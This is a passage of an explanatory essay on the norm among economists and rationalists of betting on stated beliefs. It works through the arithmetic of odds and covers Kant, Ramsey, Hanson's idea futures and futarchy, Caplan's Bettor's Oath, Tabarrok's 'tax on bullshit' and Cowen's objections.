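# Betting on Stated Beliefs: The Norm among Economists and Rationalists, and Its Practice on AI

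## How a bet expresses a belief

A bet on a belief is an agreement between two people who disagree about a factual question. They write down what would settle it, and whoever is wrong pays the other. Scientists and economists have long made such bets in public, usually for small sums. A few economists, several of them at George Mason University in Virginia, treat it as something like a rule that anyone who states a belief about the world should be willing to bet on it. The rationalists, a loose and mostly online community of people who write about clear reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, adopted the rule from them and now apply it to arguments about AI. Whether the rule is a good one depends on what a bet can reveal about the person who makes it, which even a trivial claim can show.

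Suppose a town's swimming pool closed for repairs in the autumn. Nora tells her neighbour Tom that there is no chance of it opening by the end of June, and Tom thinks it might. To bet on this, they first need a *resolution criterion*, a written test that decides who has won. Writing one takes more work than either expects, because they have to decide whether it counts if only the children's pool opens, or if there is an open day for the local paper with no swimming. They agree that Tom wins if the pool sells a member of the public a ticket to swim in the main pool on or before 30 June, and that Nora wins otherwise. Users of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, call this step "operationalizing" a belief.

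The criterion defines the event, and the money expresses the confidence behind Nora's "no chance". Each party's *stake* is what they lose if the bet goes against them. Nora, who spoke as if she were nearly certain, puts up $40, and Tom puts up $10. The *odds* are the ratio of the two stakes, here 4:1. Each party is the other's *counterparty*, the person on the other side of the bet.

### The break-even probability

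Take either party, and call their stake S, the amount they stand to win W, and their own probability of winning p. With probability p they gain W, and with probability 1 − p they lose S, so their expected gain is

pW − (1 − p)S.

This is above zero when p(S + W) is greater than S, that is, when

p > S / (S + W).

The fraction on the right is the *break-even probability*. At even odds, S and W are equal, so each side needs to think it has more than a 50% chance of winning. At 4:1, the side that risks $1 to win $4 breaks even at 1/5, or 20%, and the side that risks $4 to win $1 breaks even at 80%. At 10:1, the two sides break even at 1/11 and 10/11, or about 9% and 91%. These probabilities always add up to 100%, so any odds correspond to a single probability for the event. One party bets that the event is more likely than that, and the other bets that it is less likely.

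Now suppose Nora puts the chance of a June opening at 10% and Tom puts it at 40%. Tom stakes $10 in every case, and the table shows what each expects to gain, by their own probability.

| Odds | Nora's stake | Nora must think she wins with probability above | Tom must think he wins with probability above | Nora expects | Tom expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | $10 | 50% | 50% | +$8 | −$2 |
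| 4:1 | $40 | 80% | 20% | +$5 | +$10 |
| 10:1 | $100 | 91% | 9% | −$1 | +$34 |

At even odds Tom should refuse the bet, since he thinks the pool will probably stay shut. At 10:1 Nora should refuse, despite her confidence. At 4:1 both should accept. Both then expect to profit, even though one can win only what the other loses, because each calculates the expected profit with their own probability, and the two probabilities cannot both be right.

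Nora and Tom both expect to gain at any odds whose implied probability lies between their own estimates. Nora expects to break even at 9:1, which implies 10%, and Tom at 3:2, which implies 40%. Each party's expected gain is the total pot multiplied by the difference between their own probability and the one implied by the odds, so the midpoint gives both the same expected gain. For Nora and Tom the midpoint is 25%, or odds of 3:1, at which each expects to gain $6.

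A single bet therefore reveals only an upper or lower limit on the probability someone assigns to an event. If Nora accepts at 4:1, Tom learns that she puts the chance of the pool staying shut at 80% or more, but not how much more. If she then turns down 10:1, he learns that she puts it at no more than about 91%. These limits hold only if Nora cares solely about her expected winnings. Risk aversion, or other holdings that already gain or lose from the same event, can change the odds she accepts.

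### Kant's ducats and Ramsey's odds

The idea of testing beliefs with bets is much older than the economists who now promote it. In *Critique of Pure Reason*, first published in 1781, Kant calls betting the "usual touchstone" for telling whether someone firmly believes what they assert or has merely persuaded themselves of it. He says people often state their views as if they couldn't be wrong, but become uneasy when offered a bet. Someone may be willing to bet one ducat (a gold coin) but not ten, and would become very diffident if asked to imagine staking their whole life's happiness. Kant concludes that this kind of belief comes in degrees.

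Kant varies the size of the stake and does not mention odds. Multiplying both stakes by ten leaves S/(S + W) unchanged, so on the arithmetic alone, someone who would risk one ducat at even odds should also risk ten. Kant explains that the speaker changes their mind because the larger sum makes them notice a possibility of error they had overlooked. This claim about attention could well be true, but it differs from the claim that the speaker had a definite probability in mind all along and the bet revealed it.

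Kant also saw that a bet needs some means of settlement. He writes that he would bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets is inhabited, if any experience could settle the question. Probes have since visited all of those planets and found no inhabitants. Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager*, argues that this would have been a gamble rather than a bet, because betting requires knowing something about the matter and Kant knew nothing about other worlds.

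Kant's premise for the touchstone is that if you firmly believe something, you will bet on it. Merle also points out that refusing to bet therefore shows that you do not firmly believe it, but that a bet does not prove belief, since people also bet for fun or to look brave.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, used bets to measure the strength of a belief as well as to test it. *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926 and which was published in 1931, after his death, starts from what he regards as the established method: propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. Kant raised the stake, but this method changes the odds, and the point at which the person stops accepting gives a number. Ramsey thought the method sound in principle but inexact in practice, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy betting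 and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may itself change the opinion it is supposed to measure.

Ramsey's remedy was to replace money with outcomes that the person values more or less. Suppose you are indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives you B if some proposition is true and C if it is false. He defined your degree of belief in the proposition as the difference in value between A and C divided by that between B and C. The pool bet is a special case. Let A be not betting, worth 0, B be winning W, and C be losing S. The formula gives (0 + S)/(W + S), which is the break-even probability again.

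Ramsey also argued that degrees of belief measured this way ought to obey the laws of probability. Suppose Nora gave a 90% chance to the pool staying shut and a 40% chance to it opening. She would pay $90 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays shut and $40 for a ticket worth $100 if it opens, so she would spend $130 and get back exactly $100 either way. Anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability would accept some set of bets that guarantees a loss. The argument shows only that a person's probabilities should be consistent with one another, and someone with consistent probabilities can still be far from the truth and lose every bet.

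### Bets, markets and published probabilities

Nora and Tom made a private bet between named people. They chose the terms and the odds, each knows who is on the other side, and the loser will have a neighbour who remembers the result. People also commit themselves to probabilities in two other ways, which are easy to confuse with a private bet.

In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026), a law firm's guide to the US rules, gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if more than 8 inches of snow fall in New York City on a certain day. A trader who buys it for $0.75 gains $0.25 if that much snow falls and loses $0.75 if it doesn't, so the trader breaks even on average if the probability of the snowfall is 75%. People read prices as probabilities because the price of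 a $1 contract equals the buyer's break-even probability, leaving fees aside. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets* likewise reads a price of $0.60 as the market's collective estimate that the event has a 60% chance of happening.

A market price reflects the traders' collective belief and does not show what any one of them believes. A trader who thinks the chance of heavy snow is 76% and another who thinks it is 99% may both buy at 75 cents. Traders usually bet against strangers, and someone who quotes a market price in an argument may have staked no money in that market.

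The last kind of commitment is a published probability with no stake behind it. Most are numbers that people give in interviews and blog posts, but some forecasting sites collect them in a more disciplined way. On Metaculus, one of the largest, a user might enter 10% for a war between the United States and China before 2035. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* gives this example and stresses that the site is not a prediction market. The site scores forecasters in a way designed so that they do best by entering what they really believe.

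One common rule of this type, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If Nora believes the chance is 10% and enters 10%, her expected penalty is 0.09. If she enters 0% to sound decisive, or 20% to sound cautious, it rises to 0.10.

Some forecasters can also win money. Metaculus, for example, divides its tournament prize pools according to performance. But forecasters put up nothing of their own, so if they forecast badly they lose only a chance at the prize and some standing on a leaderboard. However, a published probability is more exact than a bet, since Nora's 10% gives her probability itself and her acceptance at 4:1 only sets a limit on it.

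People can commit to a belief about the same event in more than one way. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason and probably the norm's most persistent advocate, keeps a public list of his bets, and Metaculus runs a series of questions on how those bets will turn out. A user who publishes a 30% probability that Caplan will lose one of them has not bet against him and will not owe him anything.

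### Two forms of the norm

In its weak form, the norm is that people should be willing to bet when challenged. Caplan's "Bettor's Oath" reads, "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." The options to refine or recant make the oath less demanding. Nora may answer Tom's challenge by saying that she only meant the main pool, or that "no chance" was a figure of speech and she would put it at one in ten. Caplan defends the same latitude in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, in response to the worry that a duty to bet would penalise people for thinking aloud. He says it penalises them only if they then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

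LessWrong gives the rule in terms of probabilities. Someone who is offered a bet should generally either accept it, because they expect to profit, or change their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable. Changing the belief can make sense because the person offering the bet may know something you don't. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, looks at it, hides it, and offers to bet you at 9:1 that it came up heads. Before the offer you rightly thought the chance was 50%, and at 50% the bet strongly favors you. You would still be foolish to take it without wondering what your friend saw. If Tom's sister turns out to be the engineer in charge of the pool, Nora can honestly decline his bet, but she can hardly decline it and go on saying "no chance". LessWrong allows exceptions, such as when you doubt that the other side will pay.

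Under the strong form of the norm, onlookers should discount what a person says if that person refuses to bet on it. Alex Tabarrok's slogan, from Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), points this way, and Caplan goes much further. Caplan (2016) calls intellectuals who will not bet on their beliefs "tricksters" and "frauds", and says that he used to think people who bet were fools and now thinks people who don't are knaves. In an earlier post, *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, he argues that people keep their opinions in separate compartments, so the way to find out what someone thinks about a question is to press them to bet on that question. In his view, a normal person who then declines is being evasive. He adds in *The Silence of the Bets* that the purpose is to draw a "bright line" between serious and frivolous thinkers.

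An audience that judges a speaker's sincerity by willingness to bet is applying Kant's test, which assumes that people who firmly believe something will bet on it. Scott Sumner, an economist who chooses not to bet, rejects that assumption. Writing on Econlib in December 2024, he complained that people treat a refusal to bet as proof of insincerity because they cannot imagine any motive for it except the fear of losing.

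A more careful version of the strong form holds even if the premise is only roughly true. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado grants that betting has drawbacks but argues that the prospect of winning should often outweigh them, so a refusal still gives onlookers some information. The amount of information depends on how often sincere people refuse. Suppose an onlooker thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing, and that bluffers refuse bets 90% of the time. If sincere people refuse 10% of the time, a refusal should raise the onlooker's probability of a bluff from 50% to 90%. If sincere people refuse half the time, it should rise only to about 64%. If they refuse as often as bluffers do, it should stay at 50%.

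## The case for betting, from idea futures to "a tax on bullshit"

The modern argument for betting on beliefs began as a complaint about universities. On his web page *Idea Futures*, Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason, dates his version to autumn 1988. He set it out at length in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), a conference paper from his time as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that studies future technologies.

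Hanson thought that universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right. Journals, funders and tenure committees judge work by what insiders think of it now. Someone who is proved right twenty years later gets little for it, and may have been denied tenure in the meantime. Reviewers also risk nothing. Hanson asks what would happen if we used peer review to decide which products to manufacture, with rival manufacturers anonymously judging each proposal and losing nothing when a product they had praised didn't sell. He thought the problem was worst on questions that matter for policy, because reporters go to the scientists who exaggerate and the public loses sight of what most experts think.

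His remedy was to make academics risk something on their claims, with more to gain from unusual ones. Betting odds do this automatically. Someone who backs a theory that everyone else gives a 20% chance can win $4 for each $1 staked, while someone who sides with the majority can win only 25 cents. Hanson found a precedent from around 1651, when the established physicians had shut a group of "chemical physicians" out of the medical schools. The chemical physicians offered to take 200 or 500 sick people from the hospitals and camps, divide them between the two sides by lot, and count the funerals. The winner would collect 300 florins.

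### Idea futures

Hanson's market starts from an ordinary bet. John thinks it will rain on Monday, Mary thinks it won't, and each could give a friend $5 to hold for the winner. Instead, a bank sells Mary a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains and the other pays $10 if it doesn't, so the bank will pay out $10 either way. Mary sells the rain coupon to John for $5 and keeps the other. They now have the same stakes as in an ordinary bet, but either can sell their coupon before Monday. If rain coupons are trading at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain.

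Being able to sell a bet early matters because scientific questions can take decades to settle. Hanson points out that people of fifty buy forty-year bonds without counting on living to ninety.

In Hanson's design, a judging organisation decides on an agreed date who was right, and its fee comes out of the value of everyone's coupons. This gives traders a reason to sell before that date, and he expected that most markets would never need a verdict. Where a market is too small to pay a judge, he suggested a lottery. If judges may take at most 10% of the pot, John and Mary's $10 can't pay a meteorologist who charges $5, so the bank gambles the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If the bank wins, there is enough to pay the judge, and if it loses, the coupons are worthless and no verdict is needed.

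Hanson's main example is continental drift. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, published the theory in 1915 to general disbelief. He died an outsider in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. With idea futures, Wegener could have opened a market on drift and offered a small bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance he would be proved right. Geologists who thought this absurd would have had to bet enough money against the theory to push the price down, because ignoring or ridiculing him would have left the public estimate at 20%.

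Wegener might not have made much money, though. If he had bought at 20 cents on the dollar in 1915 and his children had sold at nearly a dollar in 1965, the fivefold gain would have come to about 3.3% a year, on top of whatever the stakes earned in the meantime. Hanson conceded that in very slow markets the extra return for being right may be too small to keep people betting, and that someone could hold the price at the wrong level, hoping the other side gives up first. He thought funders could keep a few important markets going by subsidising them.

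A subsidy would also let funders pay for the answer to a question without judging who would be good at finding it. In Hanson's hypothetical example, a foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino and spends millions subsidizing a market in the answer instead of choosing a laboratory. Researchers at one laboratory notice that traders give a 5% chance to a mass above 0.1 electronvolts. They spend about $300,000 over three years on a measurement, find that the chance is 0.1% at most, and bet against the high mass before publishing. As other traders accept the result, the price falls to 0.7%, and the laboratory sells its bets for a gain of $400,000.

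Most of the betting norm is already in this paper. Hanson imagined that academics would back their claims with at least token bets, that registries would record each person's public trades, and that the resulting scores might one day compete with publication counts. But he thought only someone who says "This is the way it is, why won't you agree?" should have to bet, not someone who offers an interesting idea to think about. Some people worried that this would brand very cautious speakers as insincere. Hanson replied that he could hardly imagine anyone who couldn't afford to risk $10 a year, and that people who fear a low score should perhaps be less opinionated. Risking $10 a year could hardly be enough to keep people honest, so the prospect of a bad public record would have to do that.

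Gambling laws mostly kept the proposal from being carried out. By June 1996 a play-money version, the Foresight Exchange, was running on the web, with over 1,500 people betting on more than 200 questions. Tabarrok, by then Hanson's colleague, quoted his 1990 proposal with approval in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* (2005), after the bookmaker Ladbrokes and New Scientist had offered odds on five scientific breakthroughs. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), economists at the Stockholm School of Economics later came closer to the proposal with a market for bets on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, an experiment that began when one of them heard about Hanson's paper over drinks.

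### Futarchy

Hanson also applied the idea to government. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), he argues that countries often adopt policies that the relevant experts know to be bad. He proposes "futarchy", in which voters decide what they want and betting markets decide how to get it. One of his examples is gun control. Here is how futarchy would handle it, with invented numbers.

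Suppose a legislature considering a gun control law opens two markets in the murder rate over the next five years. Trades in one count only if the law passes, and trades in the other count only if it fails. After the vote, everyone in the market that no longer applies gets their money back. Hanson's short manifesto, *Futarchy*, calls these "called-off bets". If the prices settle at 5.1 murders per 100,000 people with the law and 5.6 without it, a trader who expects a rate of about 5.4 either way should buy in the first market and sell in the second. One of those trades will stand whichever way the vote goes.

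So far the markets are only advisory, but in full futarchy their results are binding. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which Hanson calls GDP+ and which might include health, leisure, inequality and the environment as well as income. Traders bet on what GDP+ would be with a proposed law and without it, and the law passes if market prices clearly indicate that GDP+ would be higher with it. Somebody who thinks owning a gun is valuable in itself would have to argue for giving that some weight in GDP+, while somebody who thinks guns deter murderers would have to bet on that belief.

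The prices can mislead if officials know something that traders don't. For example, legislators might tend to pass gun laws when the police have privately warned them that murders are about to rise. Traders who suspect this will expect more murders if the law passes, even if they think it saves lives. Hanson recognises this bias in markets that only advise. The bias is an argument for letting the market decide, since a decision that follows mechanically from a public price reveals no private information.

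Futarchy makes sense only if betting markets are better than other institutions at collecting what people know. Hanson cites racetrack odds that beat racing experts, orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. But he admitted in 2000 that nobody had directly compared a speculative market with the academic-style institutions he wanted to replace, such as expert committees. He presents futarchy as an engineer's gamble, arguing that an idea with a 5% chance of working is worth pursuing if success would return thirty times the cost of trying.

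Non-experts in Hanson's markets keep quiet, either because they know they aren't experts or because they have already lost their money. Caplan wanted the same effect in ordinary arguments, where there is usually no market, so someone has to challenge the other person to bet.

### The Bettor's Oath

As a child, Caplan thought of betting as something like playing with matches, and he kept this prejudice through his twenties, until he met Hanson. People in this circle also name Julian Simon as an influence, and his wager on resource prices became the model for the practice.

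In May 2012 Caplan published *The Bettor's Oath* on Econlib, basing it on the vow of the Night's Watch in *Game of Thrones*. Those who take the oath promise to bet, refine or recant when challenged, to give a probability whenever anyone asks, and to claim certainty only where they would stake their life. They must state any reservations when they make the bet. Losers admit defeat, pay promptly and don't protest that they were "really right". Winners don't shame the loser, who in Caplan's view has far more honour than the many people who talk loosely and never bet.

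The oath ends by giving a 3% probability that something in it is wrong. A reader asked whether Caplan would therefore give 32:1 odds. He would risk $32 to win $1, so by his own estimate of a 97% chance that the oath is right, he should accept, for an expected profit of one cent. He and the reader would first have to agree on what counts as the oath being wrong, and the oath contains no test for that.

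Caplan's harsher claim, that intellectuals who refuse to bet are knaves, fits with his view that people gain by exaggerating. In *What's Libertarian About Betting?*, on Bet On It, he observes that supporters of the minimum wage don't tell voters there is a 70% chance that higher wages will outweigh lost jobs. They say that every hard-working American deserves a decent wage and that the law will provide it, because stating the odds wouldn't excite anyone. If everyone expected public figures to bet large sums on their literal words, such speeches would become expensive. A bet could only test the claim about what the law will do, however, since what workers deserve is a value judgement. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2013 that frivolous thinkers so outnumber serious ones that the serious ones are hard to find, and he hoped a betting norm would lead the frivolous to silence themselves.

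The oath justifies the word "knave" less than Caplan suggests. It lets people refine or recant instead of betting, so onlookers often can't tell whether someone who turned down a bet broke the oath. When a Twitter user asked in July 2013 why the people who favour betting don't bet more, Caplan answered, in an exchange Econlib reprinted that year, that getting wrong people to bet "is like pulling teeth". He was assuming that the people who refuse are the ones who are wrong.

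### Nate Silver's offer

The slogan came out of a quarrel over an election forecast. For months before the 2012 presidential election, Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting blog FiveThirtyEight under license to the New York Times, had put Barack Obama's chance of re-election at around 75%. The MSNBC host Joe Scarborough said that anyone who didn't think the race was a tossup was an ideologue who should stay away from typewriters and microphones until it was over. On 1 November Silver challenged him on Twitter to a $1,000 bet, later raised to $2,000, with the loser's money going to the Red Cross.

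These were even odds, which suited Silver much better than Scarborough. If we count a donation by the other man as a gain, Silver could expect to come out $1,000 ahead on the larger bet by his own estimate, while someone who thought the race was a tossup could expect to gain nothing. Any odds between even and 3:1 would have given both men a reason to accept. Scarborough had not taken the offer when the newspaper's public editor wrote about it that day, but given the odds, onlookers could not conclude much from that about whether he believed what he had said.

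Margaret Sullivan was the Times's public editor, whose job was to criticise the paper on behalf of its readers. In *Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense*, Sullivan (2012) agreed with Silver about the statistics, since one candidate can be a strong favourite even when the popular vote is close. But she thought the bet was inappropriate for a Times journalist and likely to help critics who wanted to portray him as a partisan trying to sway the outcome. Silver told her that the offer was "half playful and half serious" and that he had nothing to gain from it. Rieder (2012) defended him the next day in the American Journalism Review, in *Score This One for Nate Silver*, and Columbia Journalism Review described the episode as a clash of news cultures.

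Tabarrok, replying on Marginal Revolution, interprets Sullivan's worry as one about a conflict of interest. Once Silver has bet $2,000 on Obama, he is better off if Obama wins, and readers may wonder whether he will shade his forecasts. But the conflict exists only because Silver picked a side, and Tabarrok points out that he didn't need to. If Silver believes his model, he should be as willing to bet on Mitt Romney as on Obama at the odds it implies, and a coin toss could decide which.

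Tabarrok then proposed that the Times require such bets, in a form he called a *blind trust bet*. The Times would set aside part of Silver's salary, bet it at his model's odds on a randomly chosen side, and tell him about the bet only after the election. With a forecast of 75% and a pot of $4,000, Silver could gain or lose these amounts.

| | Obama wins | Romney wins |
|---|---|---|
| The coin gives Silver Obama | +$1,000 | −$3,000 |
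| The coin gives Silver Romney | −$1,000 | +$3,000 |
| Average, if Silver doesn't know his side | $0 | $0 |

Since Silver doesn't know his side, neither candidate's victory is worth anything to him on average, and the conflict of interest disappears.

Tabarrok adds that the arrangement would make Silver very interested in the accuracy of his forecast, and this is only partly true. Call the real chance of an Obama win p and the published forecast q. For each dollar in the pot, the Obama side expects to gain p − q and the Romney side expects to gain q − p. With a random side these average to zero whatever q is, so a forecaster who cared only about his average winnings could publish any number he liked. His forecast does affect how widely his gains and losses vary. Their variance, again per dollar in the pot, is

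p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

This equals his expected Brier penalty and is smallest when q equals p. A blind trust bet therefore rewards honesty only if the forecaster dislikes risk, and even then only weakly. If the true chance is 75%, publishing 95% instead of 75% raises the standard deviation of Silver's winnings on a $4,000 pot from about $1,730 to about $1,910.

Letting a critic choose the side would give Silver a stronger incentive. If he published 95% and a well-informed critic took Romney at those odds, Silver should expect to lose 20 cents for every dollar in the pot. But Silver could then guess which side he was on, and the conflict of interest would return.

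### Who pays the tax

Tabarrok ends his post with the argument behind its title. He says a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs anyone else, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief, and the tax is fair because bullshitters pay it to people with genuine knowledge. The metaphor was already in use at George Mason in 2009, when Cowen, who opposes the norm, wrote that he feared the norm would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan's first reaction, on Econlib that year, was that it would be a tax upon false ones.

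In money terms, the tax falls on error. Suppose a pundit says that a bill has a 90% chance of passing and accepts a bet at 9:1, risking $90 to win $10. If the real chance is 60%, his expected loss is $30, whether he is bluffing or sincerely mistaken. He can foresee that loss and will want to avoid the bet if he privately believes 60%, but he would expect to break even if he believed 90%. This is enough to support Tabarrok's claim that willingness to bet signals honest belief, though the belief may still be wrong.

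A bluffer who expects to lose can also decline the bet, which he couldn't do with an ordinary tax. Declining hurts only his reputation, and only if his audience holds refusals against people. Sincere speakers who refuse for other reasons suffer the same harm. A newspaper that required its pundits to bet, as Tabarrok wanted, would stop its own staff from declining.

Betting also taxes true claims to some extent. A forecaster whose 75% estimate is exactly right still loses a 3:1 bet one time in four, and then pays three times what he would have won. Over many bets at those odds, his gains and losses should roughly cancel, but he has still spent time agreeing on terms and had his money tied up. The payment also goes to whoever took the other side, who may have been knowledgeable or just contrary.

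Advocates also want betting to make disagreements more precise, and that benefit doesn't depend on the tax, because it comes while people are negotiating, before anyone has lost money. In 2009 Greg Mankiw, a Harvard economist, challenged Paul Krugman to bet on whether the economy would grow as fast as the Obama administration forecast. Readers of Caplan's post that year argued about whether this was a fair test. One pointed out that Krugman thought the administration's stimulus was too small, so growth could fall short of the forecast without showing that stimulus doesn't work. Another replied that negotiation is meant to address this, since each side opens with terms the other will probably reject, and if they settle on a bet, everyone can see exactly where they disagree.

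A memory of who was right takes much longer to build, and somebody has to keep the records. Hanson's 1990 example is Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who couldn't get meteorologists interested in his theory of long-term weather cycles. Corbyn bet against the bookmaker William Hill, which used odds from the official weather service, and over six months he won 80% of about 25 bets a month. Hanson put the probability of doing this by luck somewhere between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. Independence matters because if one warm spell decided twenty of the bets, Corbyn had made only one good call. Caplan accepts that a single bet shows little. He wrote on Econlib in 2017 that somebody who loses after offering 1000:1 may only have been a fool to offer such odds. He thinks a long run of wins, like his own, is much stronger evidence.

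The prospect of losing money on loose talk mainly affects people who never bet, because they expect to be challenged and moderate what they say. Hanson thought in 1990 that even the threat of being challenged to bet could improve debate. Cowen later objected that science and journalism have done well without personal bets. In *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson took this as an admission that most institutions tolerate a lot of hypocrisy.

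### Adoption by LessWrong

The norm reached the rationalists largely through Hanson. He had presented his markets in *Idea Futures*, an article in Extropy, a magazine for people interested in subjects like artificial intelligence, cryonics and mind uploading. Eliezer Yudkowsky was among those he thanked for comments on the 2000 futarchy paper, along with Caplan and Cowen. Yudkowsky later wrote for Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, and then founded LessWrong in 2009. Tabarrok's slogan also spread quickly. Before the 2012 election was over, a blogger had adopted it in Discover's *Nate Silver Will Tax Your Crap*, placed some bets on the result, and pressed readers who doubted the polls to bet against him so persistently that he admitted he was close to harassing them.

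LessWrong's own page on betting calls it "rationally virtuous" and describes a culture of betting on the site. It quotes Tabarrok's blind trust proposal and refers readers to Caplan, but its reasons are mostly about how betting helps the bettor. A real stake makes you think about exactly what you expect to happen. Losing even a small sum makes a mistake more vivid, which might improve your calibration, meaning how closely your stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Hanson wanted to repair institutions and Caplan wanted to sort serious thinkers from frivolous ones, but a LessWrong user who bets a friend $5 may mostly want to find out whether they believe what they just said, which doesn't require an audience.

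Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. It shares many members with LessWrong and drew on the same sources. Writers on its forum have reprinted the opening of Caplan's oath and worked through Hanson's futarchy paper in detail, partly to see whether markets with called-off bets could help the movement make decisions.

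## The case against betting, and the replies

Tyler Cowen, the norm's most persistent critic, is a close colleague of the people who promote it. He teaches economics at George Mason and writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok. In March 2009 a reader asked him about Krugman's refusal to bet some of his Nobel Prize money against Mankiw. Cowen shared Mankiw's doubts about the administration's growth forecast, but he argued in the Marginal Revolution post *Must you bet your views?* that scholars have no duty to bet, and that imposing one would discourage people from offering ideas.

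Part of his argument is about time. Cowen gives opinions on hundreds of economic topics, and he imagined hundreds of readers each wanting to bet him on one. He thought he should be able to refuse them all as a matter of policy. In Marginal Revolution's *Betting your views, follow-up* (2009), he added that nobody bets on more than a small share of their views, so someone who never bets differs from everyone else only in degree.

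### Investments as the real bets

Cowen also asked how the norm's defenders would feel about a duty to publish their investments, which he called their real bets. Most people have far more money in savings than they would ever bet on an argument, so their savings might be better evidence of what they think. In 2013 he used Caplan's best-known theory against him. This theory, "rational irrationality", holds that people think more rationally when their mistakes are more harmful to them. If so, large investments should be better evidence of beliefs than small bets. Cowen's idea of a portfolio included more than shares, and he thought the best evidence of what people believe was whom they marry and how they spend their money and time.

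Caplan took up the challenge in a post on Econlib (2009). He told readers that he had always saved about 30% of his after-tax income, was paying off a 30-year mortgage as slowly as possible, held all his liquid savings in international share funds, and had never actively traded. He asked them what he was betting on. Readers suggested a long life, no global catastrophe, high inflation, no new wealth tax, and slower economic growth in the US than elsewhere. One reader thought his savings rate mostly showed that he had a high income.

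Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that a portfolio would reveal everything its owner believed only if trading cost nothing and there were an asset for every possible future. Cowen's own investing also counts against his view that portfolios reveal beliefs. He buys and holds a diversified set of investments, and he wrote in 2009 that they don't necessarily reflect his views on any given day.

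Cowen's harshest challenge to Caplan was to ask why someone with such foresight doesn't own a successful hedge fund. Caplan answered on Econlib (2021) with an example. If he predicts that unemployment will fall to 4% by 1 January 2022, a critic might say that if he believed it, he would borrow all he could to buy shares in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Caplan can reply that investors may already agree with him.

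Suppose Caplan and investors both give the fall an 80% chance, while you give it 30%. Share prices already reflect the 80%, so Caplan would get only the same return on shares as anyone else. But if he bets you $100 at even odds, he expects to gain $60 and you expect to gain $40. He therefore has a good reason to bet with you and no special reason to buy shares. Even if he knew more than investors, he could profit from shares only by also working out how the fall would affect interest rates and everything else that moves share prices.

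One reader replied that if Caplan knows only what market prices already reflect, winning a bet shows only that he has found someone who knows less. This is correct, but the audience for an argument between two people often wants to find out which of them knows less.

Cowen had by then lost a bet to Caplan on unemployment. As one reader recalled the terms, Cowen gave 10:1 odds that the US rate would stay at or above 5% for the next twenty years, so he needed to be about 91% sure to expect to break even. After losing, he complained that bets lock people into positions, get them rooting for one outcome, and turn the result into a contest for status. He also thought weak wage growth still counted against Caplan's view that labour markets recover quickly.

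Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that betting locks people in only by making them state a position clearly, and that rooting for an outcome does no harm unless you can influence it. On status, he thought a failed prediction was a good reason to trust both the theory and its author somewhat less. His readers disagreed about whether betting locks people in. One noted that bettors who change their minds can buy their way out or bet the other way with someone else. Another thought people already find it hard to abandon a view they have stated in public, and that a bet makes it harder because abandoning the view then means losing. This worry is plausible, but neither Cowen nor Caplan offered evidence about it in that exchange.

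Bets can also bundle questions, though less than portfolios do. Two people might disagree about what the Federal Reserve will do and about how the economy would respond, and a bet on the unemployment rate can't separate those disagreements.

Caplan makes the stronger argument about portfolios. Cowen's point about time is harder to answer, at least for someone with a large audience. It applies even if every challenger is honest and every bet is well designed.

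### Betting against your own belief

In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2013) agrees with Caplan that people are too sure of themselves about macroeconomics, but points out that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns. Smith had bet the economist Brad DeLong that US inflation would pass 5% by 28 July 2015, and DeLong had given him odds of 50:1. On its own, that bet would suggest that Smith put the chance above 1/51, or about 2%. But Smith had also made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, giving him odds of only 25:1. Counted in pizza dinners, Smith's position was as follows.

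| | Inflation passes 5% | Inflation stays under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with DeLong | +50 | −1 |
| Bet with Chovanec | −25 | +1 |
| Total | +25 | 0 |

Smith couldn't lose, whatever he believed about inflation. If he had made the second bet 50% larger, he would have gained 12.5 dinners in one case and half a dinner in the other.

Few people arrange pairs of bets like this, but many already stand to gain or lose from the event they are arguing about. Suppose Ana owns the café next to the swimming pool that Nora and Tom were betting on. She thinks the pool has a 70% chance of opening by the end of June. If it opens, she will finish the summer with $40,000, and if it stays shut, she will have $10,000. Suppose also that doubling her money halves the value to her of an extra dollar, so that a dollar is worth four times as much to her if the pool stays shut as it is if the pool opens.

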